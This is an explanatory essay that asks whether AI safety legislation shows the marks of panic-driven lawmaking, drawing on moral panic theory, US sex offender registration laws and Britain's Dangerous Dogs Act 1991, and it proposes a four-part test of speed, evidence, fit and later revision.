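# Does AI safety legislation show the marks of panic-driven lawmaking?

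## What is panic-driven lawmaking?

Panic-driven lawmaking means making law mainly in response to a burst of public alarm, with little regard for evidence or for how the law will work. Sociologists call the alarm a moral panic when it treats a group or thing as a threat to society and goes well beyond the actual harm. The standard British example is the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which Parliament passed after a run of dog attacks. The usual example in the United States is the laws that put people convicted of sex offences on public registries.

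Some opponents of regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would put AI safety laws on the same list. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that a moral panic about AI was already feeding demands for new restrictions. Whether that description is accurate matters because a legislator who believes it can dismiss a bill without asking what the bill would do. Anyone can check it by searching the record of drafts, studies, votes and amendments for four marks: speed of drafting, evidentiary basis, breadth and fit, and later revision. Most of this checking does not require a view on how dangerous AI is, since legislators can write a law carefully or carelessly whether or not the danger is real.

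### From alarm to statute

The British sociologist Jock Young used the term "moral panic" in print in 1971, about drug abuse, and Stanley Cohen made it famous a year later with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. Cohen studied the Mods and Rockers, two teenage groups who scuffled at the English seaside in the mid-1960s. He wanted to explain why such minor disturbances provoked such a strong reaction. The press exaggerated what the teenagers had done and made them into what he called folk devils, symbols of everything that threatens decent society. Then "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" defended public morals and proposed drastic solutions. In *Megan's Laws as a Case Study in Political Stasis*, the law professor Wayne Logan (2011) points out that the perceived threat was enough to cause this reaction, even though the picture of the gangs was largely invented.

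In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out the five criteria that researchers usually use to identify a moral panic: concern about a group, hostility towards it, wide agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, meaning that the alarm starts and fades quickly.

Brian Klocke and Glenn Muschert later divided the course of a panic into three phases, and Catherine Carpenter's *Panicked Legislation* (2022) builds on their scheme. In the first phase, cultivation, reporters and campaigners (whom sociologists call moral entrepreneurs) repeat a simple message until people take it for fact. The second, operation, usually begins with a trigger event that the media magnify, such as an attack, death or scandal. The authorities respond with surveillance, new agencies and new penalties. In the last phase, dissipation, public attention moves elsewhere,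 but the statutes remain.

Carpenter illustrates this with the "superpredator". In November 1995 John DiIulio, then a Princeton professor, warned in *The Weekly Standard* that a generation of remorseless, violent teenagers was coming. Juvenile arrests for violent crime had just begun to fall, and they kept falling. States nonetheless made it easier to try children as adults, and California lowered the age for transfer to adult court to fourteen. The predicted wave never came, but correcting the law took far longer than the scare had lasted. The US Supreme Court ended life sentences without parole for juveniles in non-homicide cases in 2010, and California's voters restricted transfers to adult court in 2016.

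### What makes a statute panicked

Carpenter briefly defines panicked legislation as law "hastily crafted and without empirically sound data or reason". At the end of individual cases, she adds that such laws are over-inclusive, that nobody overturns them, and that they are hard to overturn. Haste and missing data concern how legislators made a law, over-inclusiveness concerns its text, and the other two traits concern what happens after it passes.

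Carpenter's example of over-inclusiveness comes from Georgia, where the state's highest court ruled in 2010 that a man had to register as a sex offender because he had robbed and falsely imprisoned an underage girl who sold him drugs. The crime had no sexual motive. Such a law is overbroad because it covers much conduct that does not cause the harm it is aimed at. Her example of a law that lasts is California's three-strikes law, which followed the kidnapping and murder of Polly Klaas by a man with a long criminal record. Courts imposed life sentences under it for stealing golf clubs or videotapes. Scholars found little effect on crime, and the Los Angeles district attorney stopped charging most non-violent offences as third strikes. Carpenter classes it as a law that nobody overturns, which is true, but California's voters narrowed it considerably in 2012.

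Staying power is the weakest of Carpenter's criteria taken alone, since good laws last too. A trigger event does not make a law panicked either, as one of Carpenter's own examples shows. After a drunk driver killed her thirteen-year-old daughter, Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving, and states passed stricter drunk-driving laws partly in response. The case had all the outward signs of a panic, including legislators in a hurry to help, but Carpenter counts the laws as a success because they changed how people behave.

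Carpenter also borrows the idea of "crime control theater" from psychologists who study law. A law counts as theatre if it reacts to a moral panic, the public and officials accept and promote it without question, it appeals to a mythical story about the crime, and it fails when researchers measure its effects. Her example is the removal of shoes at airports, which shows travellers that the government is acting but does very little to protect them. Such a law can more plainly be called symbolic law, meaning law that shows concern but does little to reduce the harm it names. Nobody can apply the test of measured failure until years of results have come in, so a critic who calls a new law theatre is predicting that it will fail.

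Logan, who has studied the same registration laws for decades, answered Carpenter in a volume of essays in her honour. Logan (2025), in *The Perils of Panicked Legislation*, admires the article and accepts most of what it reports, but he thinks "moral panic" is an imperfect fit because the Mods and Rockers did almost no harm, whereas sexual offending does a great deal. He writes that whether registries are a sensible response to that harm is another matter. This objection is more serious than his polite tone suggests. Cohen's model starts from a disproportionate fear, and if the danger is grave, the fear may not be disproportionate, however bad the statute turns out to be. The narrower claim that the law does not fit the danger survives the objection, and one can argue about it without deciding whether the public was hysterical.

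He also reports that Carpenter's proposed remedy failed in Pennsylvania, which had looked like the most promising place to try it. She wanted courts to strike down registration laws under the irrebuttable presumption doctrine, a rule from US Supreme Court cases of the 1970s that bars statutes from resting on a factual assumption that is not universally true. Here the assumption was that people who commit sex offences are especially likely to commit more. Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected the challenge in 2024, holding that the challengers had not shown a scientific consensus that sexual offenders are no more likely to commit further sexual crimes than groups who do not have to register. Acting on thin evidence should therefore be treated as a separate failing from being wrong, since legislators can act on thin evidence even when no one can prove in court that they were wrong.

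### The registration laws

In October 1989 a stranger abducted eleven-year-old Jacob Wetterling in Minnesota. Senator David Durenberger argued that a list of convicted sex offenders would have helped the police in the first hours of the search, and in May 1991 he proposed a federal law requiring every state to keep one. The proposal failed, and he tried again in 1993 with Representative Jim Ramstad. The list was for police investigations and background checks on people who work with children, and the public would not see it.

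On 29 July 1994, Jesse Timmendequas raped and murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka, who lived across the street from him in Hamilton Township, New Jersey. He had two earlier convictions for sex offences. *Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Bachar, 2009) reports that he had already served a maximum sentence, so the state could not have held him longer. His neighbours reportedly knew nothing of his record, and Megan's mother, Maureen Kanka, said her daughter would be alive if they had known about it.

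The speaker of New Jersey's Assembly, who was running for the US Senate, declared a legislative emergency, which let the bills go to the floor without the usual committee debate. Both houses passed them unanimously, and the governor signed Megan's Law on 31 October 1994, three months and two days after the murder. In Congress, members of the House insisted that the pending Wetterling bill should allow the police to tell communities about the people on the list. The Jacob Wetterling Act included that power when President Clinton signed it on 13 September 1994 as part of a $30 billion crime bill. A federal Megan's Law, also passed with unanimous support, followed in May 1996 and required public notification where the earlier act had only allowed it.

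States that did not comply risked losing a tenth of their main federal grant for criminal justice. According to Logan, only a few states had any registration laws in the late 1980s, and none notified the public. All fifty had registries by 1996 and public notification by 1999.

Congress moved at different speeds on the two parts of the law. Registration took more than three years from the first bill and nearly five from the trigger event, which is an ordinary pace for a federal law. Public notification took forty-six days from the murder to the president's signature. When a statute combines slow and hurried parts in this way, its date of passage hides the difference.

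The evidence for both parts was poor. Ramstad told the House that people who sexually abuse children keep reoffending "to the point of compulsion". In the follow-up studies that Logan reviews, between 5 and 14 per cent of sex offenders committed another sex offence within three to six years, and 24 per cent within fifteen. Those figures leave out crimes that victims never report, and Nicholas Scurich and Richard John have used a simulation to argue that the true rates are much higher. Their critics reply that the result follows from the simulation's assumptions. Logan himself says that some groups, such as men who abuse boys outside their own families, do reoffend at alarming rates. But the claim in Congress was about the whole class, and no study he cites supports a claim that broad.

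The laws also did not match the way most of these crimes happen. Strangers accounted for 7 per cent of reported sexual offences against children between 1991 and 1996, relatives for 34 per cent and acquaintances for 59 per cent. Most sex crimes are also first offences, committed by people no registry could have listed. Carpenter and Logan both explain the mismatch with two ideas about how people misjudge risk. People judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall an example, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In this case, everyone could recall Megan Kanka. When their emotions run high, people also focus on how terrible an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect.

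Sex offender registration laws have covered a broad range of conduct. States have at various times required people to register for public urination, for adultery where one party was under eighteen and, in Alabama, for displaying an obscene bumper sticker.

Zgoba, Witt and colleagues (2008) also tested whether the law worked in New Jersey. Their study, *Megan's Law*, was funded by the US Department of Justice and examined sexual offending in the state over time, reoffending by known offenders, and the cost of running the scheme. According to the abstract from NCJRS (2008), the federal government's criminal-justice reference service, the law had no effect on how soon known sex offenders were rearrested. It also did not reduce sexual reoffending, change the type of offence, or affect first-time offences. The researchers doubted that the growing costs were justifiable.

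The null result from New Jersey needs some care, because sexual reoffending that leads to an arrest is uncommon and a study can easily miss a modest benefit. In a federal follow-up of 9,691 men whom fifteen states released in 1994, police re-arrested 5.3 per cent for a new sex crime within three years. But Logan also cites a 2023 meta-analysis of twenty-five years of research for his statement that registration and notification are not effective in controlling crime. He does allow that some research suggests registration without public notification may do a little good. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model statutes, has accordingly proposed a registry closed to the general public, which is close to what Durenberger asked for in 1991. Public notification, which Congress added in the forty-six days, has the least support in later research of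 any part of the Wetterling Act.

### Laws that grew

On Cohen's model, we would expect the alarm to pass and legislators to eventually repeal or fix the laws it produced. American legislators had done this before. From the late 1930s, after a few highly publicised crimes, many states passed laws to commit "sexual psychopaths" to psychiatric institutions. By the 1970s they had repealed those laws or stopped using them. The registration laws, however, stayed in force, and Logan tried to explain why in a 2011 article.

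Congress modified or broadened the sex offender registration scheme in 1996, 1997, 1998, 2000, 2003 and 2005. In 2006 it replaced the scheme with the stricter Adam Walsh Act, which extended registration to some juveniles and classified people by their conviction rather than their individual risk. In 1986, Illinois required registration for four offences, and only after a second conviction. By 2011 it required registration for thirty offences, after a first conviction. The number of people on registries nationwide rose from 277,000 in 1998 to more than 700,000 by about 2011. Congress did not order a serious evaluation of registration until twelve years after making it a condition of federal money, in the same 2006 Act that tightened the rules.

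Logan borrows two terms from political science: path dependence, in which an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt, and lock-in, in which leaving becomes too difficult. Politicians don't lose elections by leaving a tough law alone. Repeal is harder still when the law is named after a murdered child, because opposing Megan's Law looks like opposing Megan. Agencies and private data firms grew up around the sex-offender registries and had reason to defend them, while almost nobody would speak for the people the laws burdened. Evidence did little to change opinion. In one Florida community, 73 per cent of residents said they would support such laws even if the laws did nothing to reduce crime. When New Jersey's preliminary findings came out in 2007, Megan's mother, Maureen Kanka, responded that she knew the law worked because people e-mailed her about it all the time.

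Some scholars describe all this as a perpetual panic. Logan disagrees, and a national review of state laws by Robert Lytle supports him. Lytle concluded that panics may have triggered the original statutes, but that many later changes were minor definitional or procedural adjustments. He also found that the changes varied too much in timing and content from state to state for a nationwide panic to explain them. On this view, ordinary political caution kept the laws going after fear got them started.

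One mark of panic is that legislators only add to a law, rather than narrowing or correcting it, when evidence comes in against it. The number of amendments is a poor measure of this. Congress amended the sex offender registration laws constantly, so counting amendments would wrongly suggest that it was learning from experience. Whether a law survives is also weak evidence. The registration laws do badly on narrowing and correction, with some exceptions. California dropped consensual sodomy from its list in 1997, several states exempted teenagers who had consensual sex with other teenagers, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the state could not make people register for non-sexual crimes. Patty Wetterling, Jacob's mother, campaigned for the first federal law but came to criticize what legislators later added to it.

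### The AI laws

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 with an impact assessment, an official study of a proposed law's expected costs, benefits and alternatives. The Act came into force in August 2024. It puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI in listed sensitive uses or as a safety part of regulated products. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for the largest of these because of "systemic risk".

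The American state bills concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually rely on a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a law applies to a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. California and New York both enacted frontier-model laws in 2025. Other AI laws, such as those on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, have followed particular deaths or scandals and at first sight look more like Megan's Law.

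An executive order is a US president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. Joe Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

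## How was the Dangerous Dogs Act made, and did it fail?

Parliament took 51 days to pass the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, not one day, as is often said. Ministers presented the bill on 4 June. The House of Commons rushed it, taking all the main stages in a single sitting that ended in the small hours of 11 June, but the House of Lords worked on it until late July. Before the bill was presented, the minister in charge had gone from rejecting a ban on breeds of dog to announcing one in only three days.

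### From a television interview to a ban

On 8 May 1991 two pit bull terriers jumped out of a fenced compound in Lincolnshire and attacked Frank Tempest, severely injuring his face. Another pit bull attacked its owners' two-year-old grandchild. On 18 May a third attack badly injured Rucksana Khan, a six-year-old girl in Bradford.

The home secretary, Kenneth Baker, appeared on David Frost's television programme the next day and dismissed the idea of banning breeds. He said New York had tried it and had to repeal the law because it was unenforceable. Monday's newspapers were harsh, and the *Daily Star* ran the headline "You Wet Windbag". On Tuesday the prime minister, John Major, said that such dogs had no place in people's homes, and the government banned their import from midnight. On Wednesday 22 May Baker announced a ban on breeding and owning them. In June Roy Hattersley, speaking for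 the Labour opposition, read the Frost interview back to Baker, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of debates. Baker did not dispute it, but complained that people who had accused ministers of never listening now accused them of listening too much.

MPs had called for a ban before the Bradford attack. One Labour member had called for an import ban eight years before the Act. In March 1990 Labour proposed controls on dangerous dogs, but the government voted them down, and that May some fifty MPs signed a motion for a ban. On 14 May 1991, four days before the attack, the Labour MP Terry Lewis put down a motion, *Control Of Dangerous Breeds Of Dogs* (1991), that called for the humane destruction of pit bulls and Japanese tosas. He later told the Commons that he had made the suggestion to "raise the temperature of the debate", and that nobody was more surprised than he was when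 Baker took it up.

The government had already published a consultation paper, *The Control of Dogs*, on 27 June 1990, proposing a new offence of letting any dog get dangerously out of control (Hansard 1990). The 1991 Act included that offence. But when John MacGregor, the leader of the House, cited the consultation in June 1991, he conceded that the proposals planned to follow from it concerned dogs other than fighting dogs. Ministers had spent a year on the offence for all dogs and a few days on the decision to ban breeds. The American law on sex offender registration and public notification similarly had a slow part and a hurried part.

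Baker consulted quickly once he had changed his mind. He met the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), the Kennel Club and the British Veterinary Association on 21 May, and reported that all three wanted fighting dogs gone. The talks also changed the policy. In his statement of 22 May, recorded in Hansard, he expected that owners would have to put their dogs down unless neutering proved to make them safe. By 10 June he was offering owners a way to keep their dogs.

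### The evidence against pit bulls

The statistical case for singling out pit bulls was better than the Act's reputation suggests. The Metropolitan Police recorded 468 dog attacks on people in London in 1990, of which pit bulls made 111 and alsatians 86. Critics of the bill correctly used these figures to show that a ban would leave three quarters of the problem untouched. But MPs put the number of pit bulls nationwide at roughly 10,000, among some seven million dogs. If London had a tenth of the country's dogs, then even if every pit bull lived there, only about one London dog in seventy would have been a pit bull, against nearly one attack in four. These numbers are rough, since nobody had counted the dogs and police officers may have been quick to call any muscular dog a pit bull, but the errors would have to be very large to close that gap.

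Besides the statistics, much of Baker's evidence was anecdotal. He told MPs that a pit bull had "a pressure in its head of 1,000 lb per square inch", and he quoted an animal psychologist who believed that all pit bulls go bad. When Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, asked for the scientific evidence of a lust for blood, Baker answered a different part of his question. Baker himself had raised enforcement as an objection on the Sunday. He now said he had definitions that would stand up, but admitted that cross-breeds were "very difficult to define scientifically or legally".

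The evidence for banning the tosa was different, because Britain had only one. Earl Ferrers, who took the bill through the Lords, said he had been told that the breed could grow to the size of a donkey. Lord Houghton of Sowerby, a Labour peer, had visited the dog and said he was on friendly terms with it. Baker argued that banning a breed is much easier before it becomes common, and he thought the government should have acted on pit bulls in 1976. This argument is reasonable and does not depend on the attacks of May 1991.

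### One night in the Commons and a month in the Lords

Baker presented the bill on 4 June, with the prime minister among its sponsors, as Hansard records. On 10 June MacGregor asked the Commons to approve a guillotine, a timetable motion that cuts off debate at fixed hours. Under it, MPs would debate the principle of the bill until 10 pm, a national dog registration scheme until 1 am and every other amendment until 3 am, and finish by 4 am.

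MacGregor's reasons for the hurry, recorded in Hansard, were partly practical. The government wanted muzzling and the ban on breeding in force for the summer. Owners needed several months to decide what to do before possession became an offence on 30 November. If the bill did not pass before the summer recess, that date might slip to the end of February, and breeders might use any delay to produce more dogs. An import ban without a matching domestic ban would also breach Britain's international obligations.

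Several MPs who wanted something done about dangerous dogs thought this was a bad way to do it. Nicholas Budgen, a Conservative, asked for a proper gap between the debate on principle and the detailed examination of clauses, so that owners could read the bill and write to their MPs. The ban on possession would not start until the end of November, so he thought there was time for this. Another Conservative, Richard Shepherd, compared the bill with the Football Spectators Act 1989, which ministers had also rushed through as a matter of life and death and which was now doing nothing. Tony Banks of Labour called the bill "knee-jerk legislation". Bob Cryer, whose Bradford home was a mile and a half from where the dog had attacked Rucksana Khan, predicted that the bill would be a mess and that ministers would have to come back with another to amend it.

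The House voted by 280 to 56 for the guillotine, which set a timetable for debating the bill. Labour's leadership supported the bill and chose not to oppose the guillotine, although Hattersley said the House would have finished sooner if it had not set aside three hours to argue about the guillotine.

Labour's John Cunningham thought ministers wanted the guillotine so that the next vote on a national dog register would fall in the middle of the night, when reporters had gone home. Many Conservatives wanted a register, and the government, which opposed it, had won earlier votes by margins of only 13, 12 and 3. Baker denied trying to avoid a debate, and the government won the vote by 43. If Cunningham was even partly right, some of the haste came from party management, and ministers used public alarm as an excuse. The rest of the bill suffered, because MPs had two hours, from one in the morning,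 to debate nine groups of amendments on matters such as rottweilers and compensation for victims.

The Lords moved at a more ordinary pace. Peers debated the principle on 25 June and the detail on 10 July, when their speeches on the bill filled about 50,000 words of Hansard. They returned to it on 18 July and again the following week. The Commons considered their amendments on 24 July, and the bill received royal assent on 25 July. The story that Parliament passed it in a day may come partly from Houghton, who was still complaining in Hansard (1995) that it had passed "in another place in eight hours flat". Peers call the Commons "another place", so quoting him without those words wrongly implies that the bill went through the whole of Parliament in eight hours.

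Other European governments faced similar attacks. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, compared dangerous-dog policies across several western European countries, and then looked more closely at Britain and Germany. They found that in the right political conditions, even a single dog bite can leave policymakers with a "forced choice", and for a while the usual obstacles to new policy disappear. But institutions still shaped the response, so alarm alone does not explain what a government does. This fits the British case well, since Major's government had a majority of about a hundred, an opposition that agreed with the main aim, and a procedure for closing debate. An equally frightened government without these might have had to move more slowly.

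### How the law worked

Section 1 of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (1991) named two types of dog, the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and let the home secretary add others that appeared to him to be bred for fighting. He soon added two South American types, the dogo Argentino and the fila Brasileiro. The four are usually called banned breeds, though the pit bull is a cross rather than a breed. It has no pedigree papers like those that identify a rottweiler, and no DNA test could identify it. The Act covers any dog "of the type known as the pit bull terrier", which in practice means any dog that looks like one, whatever its parentage or behaviour.

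Owners had until 30 November 1991 to have the dog put down or get it exempted. If they had it put down, they could claim a payment, which Baker expected to be about £50. To keep it, they had to give their details to the police, have a vet neuter and mark the dog, insure it against injury to other people, and pay for a certificate of exemption. The dog then had to wear a muzzle and a lead in public for the rest of its life. An owner who did neither, or who broke any condition of the exemption, faced up to six months in prison, and a court that convicted him had to order the dog's destruction, however gentle it was.

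The Act also reversed the usual burden of proof. Section 5 of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* required courts to presume that a dog was of a banned type if the prosecutor alleged it, unless the owner showed otherwise. Lord Campbell of Alloway, a Conservative barrister, tried to make prosecutors produce a vet's certificate first. According to Hansard, Ferrers, the minister, replied that vets found it much easier to say that a dog was not a pit bull than to certify that it was. He was asking owners to carry the burden of proof because the state would find it difficult. Viscount Bledisloe, another barrister, thought the vets' point was backwards, and noted that anyone could bring a private prosecution over a corgi and leave its owner to find an expert. The government's main concession was to cut the notice that owners had to give of their evidence from 21 days to 14.

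Section 3, which came out of the 1990 consultation, makes it an offence to let a dog of any kind be dangerously out of control, with up to two years in prison if the dog injured someone. The offence depends on the dog's conduct, so it is tied much more closely to the harm. As first passed, though, the section applied only in public places and on private land where the dog had no right to be. Many dogs bite people at home, and Lewis complained during the debate that it left out private property.

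Section 3, the part of the Act that had been consulted on, had drafting problems of its own. In *Rafiq v DPP*, a case about that section and the meaning of "dangerously out of control", Mr Justice Popplewell called the Act "a piece of Delphic legislation" that Parliament had introduced in great haste. Critics often quote him, and Wade agrees with him on both counts in *The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is both Delphic and obscure*. Sir Nicholas Bonsor, a Conservative MP, had queried the definition on 10 June, and Baker had promised to write to him. A year of consultation had tested whether people liked the idea of the offence but had not fixed the wording, which was the job of the committee debate that the Commons cut short.

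### Whether attacks fell

In the study that opponents of the ban cite most often, Klaassen and colleagues looked at cases in one urban emergency department before the Act came into force and again two years later. They concluded, according to a summary by the ABA, that the pit bull ban had no significant effect on dog attacks.

This is weak evidence that the ban failed, because a study of that kind could hardly have detected success. If a hospital department treats about a hundred dog bites in each counting period, chance alone will typically make two counts differ by about fourteen. If pit bulls caused a quarter of those bites, removing every pit bull would lower the count by 25, which would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The real effect had to be smaller, because exempted pit bulls were still alive two years later, and pit bulls probably caused a lower share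 of ordinary hospital-treated bites than the quarter of attacks they accounted for in London police records. The same ABA summary describes a study from Aragon in Spain, where a similar law could not have reduced total bites much because the listed breeds accounted for only 2.4 per cent of reported bites before it, and 3.5 per cent after.

In a longer series, Tulloch and colleagues found in 2021 that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15 in 2018, with most of the increase among adults. Deaths are much rarer, but the Office for National Statistics counted sixteen in England and Wales in 2023, after years in single figures. Campaigners have long used such figures against the Act. One supporter of a replacement bill, quoted in VetClick's *The People's Dog Control Bill pushes on to committee stage*, said that bites had risen by 79 per cent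 in London in five years and blamed the existing law. But these totals cover every breed, and they also depend on how many dogs people keep and how readily hospitals admit patients. They show that the Act as a whole did not bring dog bites under control, but not what would have happened without a ban on pit bulls.

The organisations that Baker consulted in 1991 have since turned against breed bans. Two veterinary bodies, BVA and BSAVA (2021), called for the repeal of section 1 and for laws based on "deed not breed". The RSPCA (2024) said the evidence suggests that breed bans do not reduce bites. These organisations campaign on the subject, but by Baker's account they supported breed bans when the Act passed, so their opposition is hard to attribute to a long-held bias.

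*Assessing the Dangerous Dogs Act*, a 2000 paper by Christopher Hood, Robert Baldwin and Henry Rothstein, found the Act less of a failure than its reputation suggests. Whether it failed depends on what one expected of it. Baker told MPs that the aim was to rid the country of fighting dogs. He never promised that section 1 would reduce bites by spaniels and collies, and he offered section 3 for those. Critics who judge the ban by total bites are therefore using a standard that Baker did not set. Even by his own standard, the result is mixed. William Hague, then a young Conservative MP, said that the bill would eventually make pit bulls extinct in Britain, and more than thirty years later prosecutors still need guidance on how to identify them. But nobody knows how common pit bulls would have become if owners had been free to breed and import them.

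The ban's record is poor, though less absurd than its critics claim. It targeted dogs that did seem unusually dangerous, but no good study has shown that it reduced attacks. The burden on owners of harmless dogs was certain, because Parliament had written it into the Act.

### What Parliament changed

Some early critics wanted a wider Act and others a more lenient one. In November 1993, after a dog killed a child, the Labour MP Graham Allen put down a motion, *Control Of Dangerous Dogs (No.2)* (1993), which called the Act "totally inadequate" and asked for a wider law with a register of all dogs. Houghton wanted relief for owners, and Hansard (1995) shows that he had brought three amending bills to the Lords by December 1995. He died in 1996, but the Dangerous Dogs (Amendment) Act 1997 granted much of what he had asked for. Courts no longer had to order the death of every banned dog, and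 could instead put one that posed no danger to the public on the register of exempted dogs, which had closed in 1991.

Cryer's prediction of an amending bill came true after six years. The amendment softened the harshest part of the Act, something American legislators rarely managed with sex offender registration. Parliament kept the ban and the reversed burden of proof. In 2014 it extended the section 3 offence to private property, closing another gap that MPs had noticed on the night of 10 June.

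The next big change widened the breed ban. In September 2023 a dog identified as an XL Bully, a large type of American bully, attacked an eleven-year-old girl in Birmingham, and a few days later two dogs killed a man in Staffordshire. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a ban the day after the second attack. He did not need a new Act, because section 1 already let ministers add types by order. Peers had worried about this power in July 1991. Ferrers assured them that the government would not use it against breeds already in the country, and Hansard records Lord Kilbracken replying that everyone knew how little a verbal assurance meant. The XL Bully ban did not break that assurance, because the type came to Britain much later.

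Ministers made the order for England and Wales on 31 October 2023, about six weeks after Sunak's promise. Breeding and selling the dogs became illegal at the end of December, and keeping one without an exemption in February 2024. The government again defined the type by its appearance, this time in a published guide with measurements. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Dangerous Dog Offences*, an owner who disputes a dog's type still has to prove that it is not a banned one.

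## How can a law be tested for the marks of panic?

A reader can test a law for panic by checking a few facts about each of the four marks and scoring each mark as present, partly present or absent. It may be too early to score a new law on later revision. Parts of a law with different histories need separate scores, as the two main parts of the Dangerous Dogs Act do. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a rushed law that fits the danger and a slow law that doesn't could get the same total.

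| Mark | What to look up | What points to panic | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of drafting | Days from trigger event to bill, and from bill to enactment; stages skipped | The text first appears after the trigger event, and legislators skip or squeeze the usual stages | Earlier public drafts or consultations on the same provision; a normal timetable; a real deadline |
| Evidentiary basis | What the drafters commissioned, cited or ignored | They relied on anecdotes or left relevant research unanswered | They compared alternatives and changed the text because of what they learned |
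| Breadth and fit | Whom the law covers who does not cause the harm; whether its duties would reduce the harm | Many harmless people carry the burden, or full obedience would change little | The duties attach to the conduct that causes the harm |
| Later revision | What changed, how soon, at whose request and why | Early repairs of drafting mistakes, or repeated additions despite contrary evidence | Corrections that follow evidence; a planned review that could really change the law |

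### Speed of drafting

Legislatures work at different speeds, so a bill's pace should be compared with how the same legislature handles its ordinary bills, not with a fixed number of days. For Britain, the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) lists the usual signs of fast-tracking. Ministers take a bill through every Commons stage, or two or more Lords stages, in one day. They may also shorten the normal gaps between stages or recall Parliament to pass the bill. The committee counted more than thirty such bills in about twenty years, which one witness put at less than 5 per cent of the total.

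Lawmakers sometimes face a real deadline. In June 2008 Britain's highest court ruled that the use of anonymous witnesses had made a murder trial unfair, which put other convictions at risk. Parliament changed the law within weeks, but ministers still consulted the Law Society, which represents solicitors and believed it had influenced the result. But the campaign group JUSTICE told the committee that the problem had been obvious for quite some time, so the government could have started earlier.

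A fast law can also rest on long preparation. Parliament passed an anti-terrorism act at great speed after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, but the Home Office had drawn up plans for one the year before. Clive Walker, a professor of criminal justice, objected to the secrecy of those plans more than to their existence. A test of speed should count a secret draft for less than a published one, because nobody outside government had a chance to find its mistakes. Taking longer does not guarantee good drafting, though. The Dangerous Dogs Act's offence for dogs of any breed was badly worded despite a year of consultation.

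### Evidentiary basis

One of the best-documented charges of ignored evidence concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of its rules. Companies had to staff their audit committees entirely with independent directors and have executives certify the accounts. They could no longer lend money to executives or buy most consulting services from their own auditors. Romano reviewed the research on such rules and concluded that they were unlikely to help investors. A few speakers in Congress hinted that this research existed, but nobody followed it up. The ban on loans was added to the bill on the Senate floor without debate, replacing a milder rule that required companies to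 disclose such loans.

The research was less one-sided than this suggests. Romano lists sixteen studies of audit committees. Five found fewer signs of misreporting or fraud at companies whose committees were fully independent, and the other eleven found no such link. Seven of the sixteen are dated after the Act passed, though at least one of those was circulating as a draft in 2001. Congress therefore ignored an unsettled debate, and the evidence mark is still present because it concerns whether legislators looked at the research. Legislators who read conflicting studies and then choose a side have done their job, even if they choose wrongly.

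Official hearings and studies deserve some suspicion because a government can commission them to support a decision it has already made. A change in the law's text is better evidence against panic if it is traceable to something the drafters learned.

### Breadth and fit

A law can fit its problem badly by being symbolic or by being overbroad, and British anti-terrorism law has an example of each. In 1998, after a bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, Parliament returned from its summer recess and passed an act in two days. Its main provision let prosecutors use a senior police officer's opinion as evidence that someone belonged to a banned group. A decade later, the chief prosecutors for England and Wales and for Northern Ireland told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that they knew of no prosecution that had relied on it. In Northern Ireland, the police had never been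 willing to disclose the intelligence behind an officer's opinion. The provision therefore looks symbolic. The act that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 was overbroad. In 2008, ministers used its asset-freezing powers against Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank.

Hurried bills also attract unrelated provisions. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the committee that officials find it nearly irresistible to add "one or two things from the back pocket" to an emergency bill. Such additions need checking, but a provision unrelated to the trigger event can still be sensible. The US Congress tightened its drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. *New Rules for New Drugs*, a history, points out that Congress also told regulators to check whether drugs worked, although nobody had complained that thalidomide didn't.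 A fair test compares a provision with the harm it is meant to reduce, in this case useless medicines, even if a different harm prompted the bill.

### Later revision

Legislators may amend a law to repair hasty work, to make an adjustment they planned from the start, to please a lobby, or because a new government dislikes what the old one did. Only the first is a sign of panic, and it can be hard to distinguish from the others without examining the amendment closely.

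Lobbying is the hardest to recognise. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that in normal times investors are too scattered to match the financial industry's influence, but a crash lets ambitious politicians organise them long enough to pass a reform. Then public attention fades, regulators apply the law half-heartedly, and the industry gets parts of it removed. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, was already following the curve by 2012, when regulators had relaxed its rules on executive pay. If a law is weakened early, it may therefore have been badly made, or it may only have had powerful opponents. It helps to find out who asked for the change and what evidence they offered.

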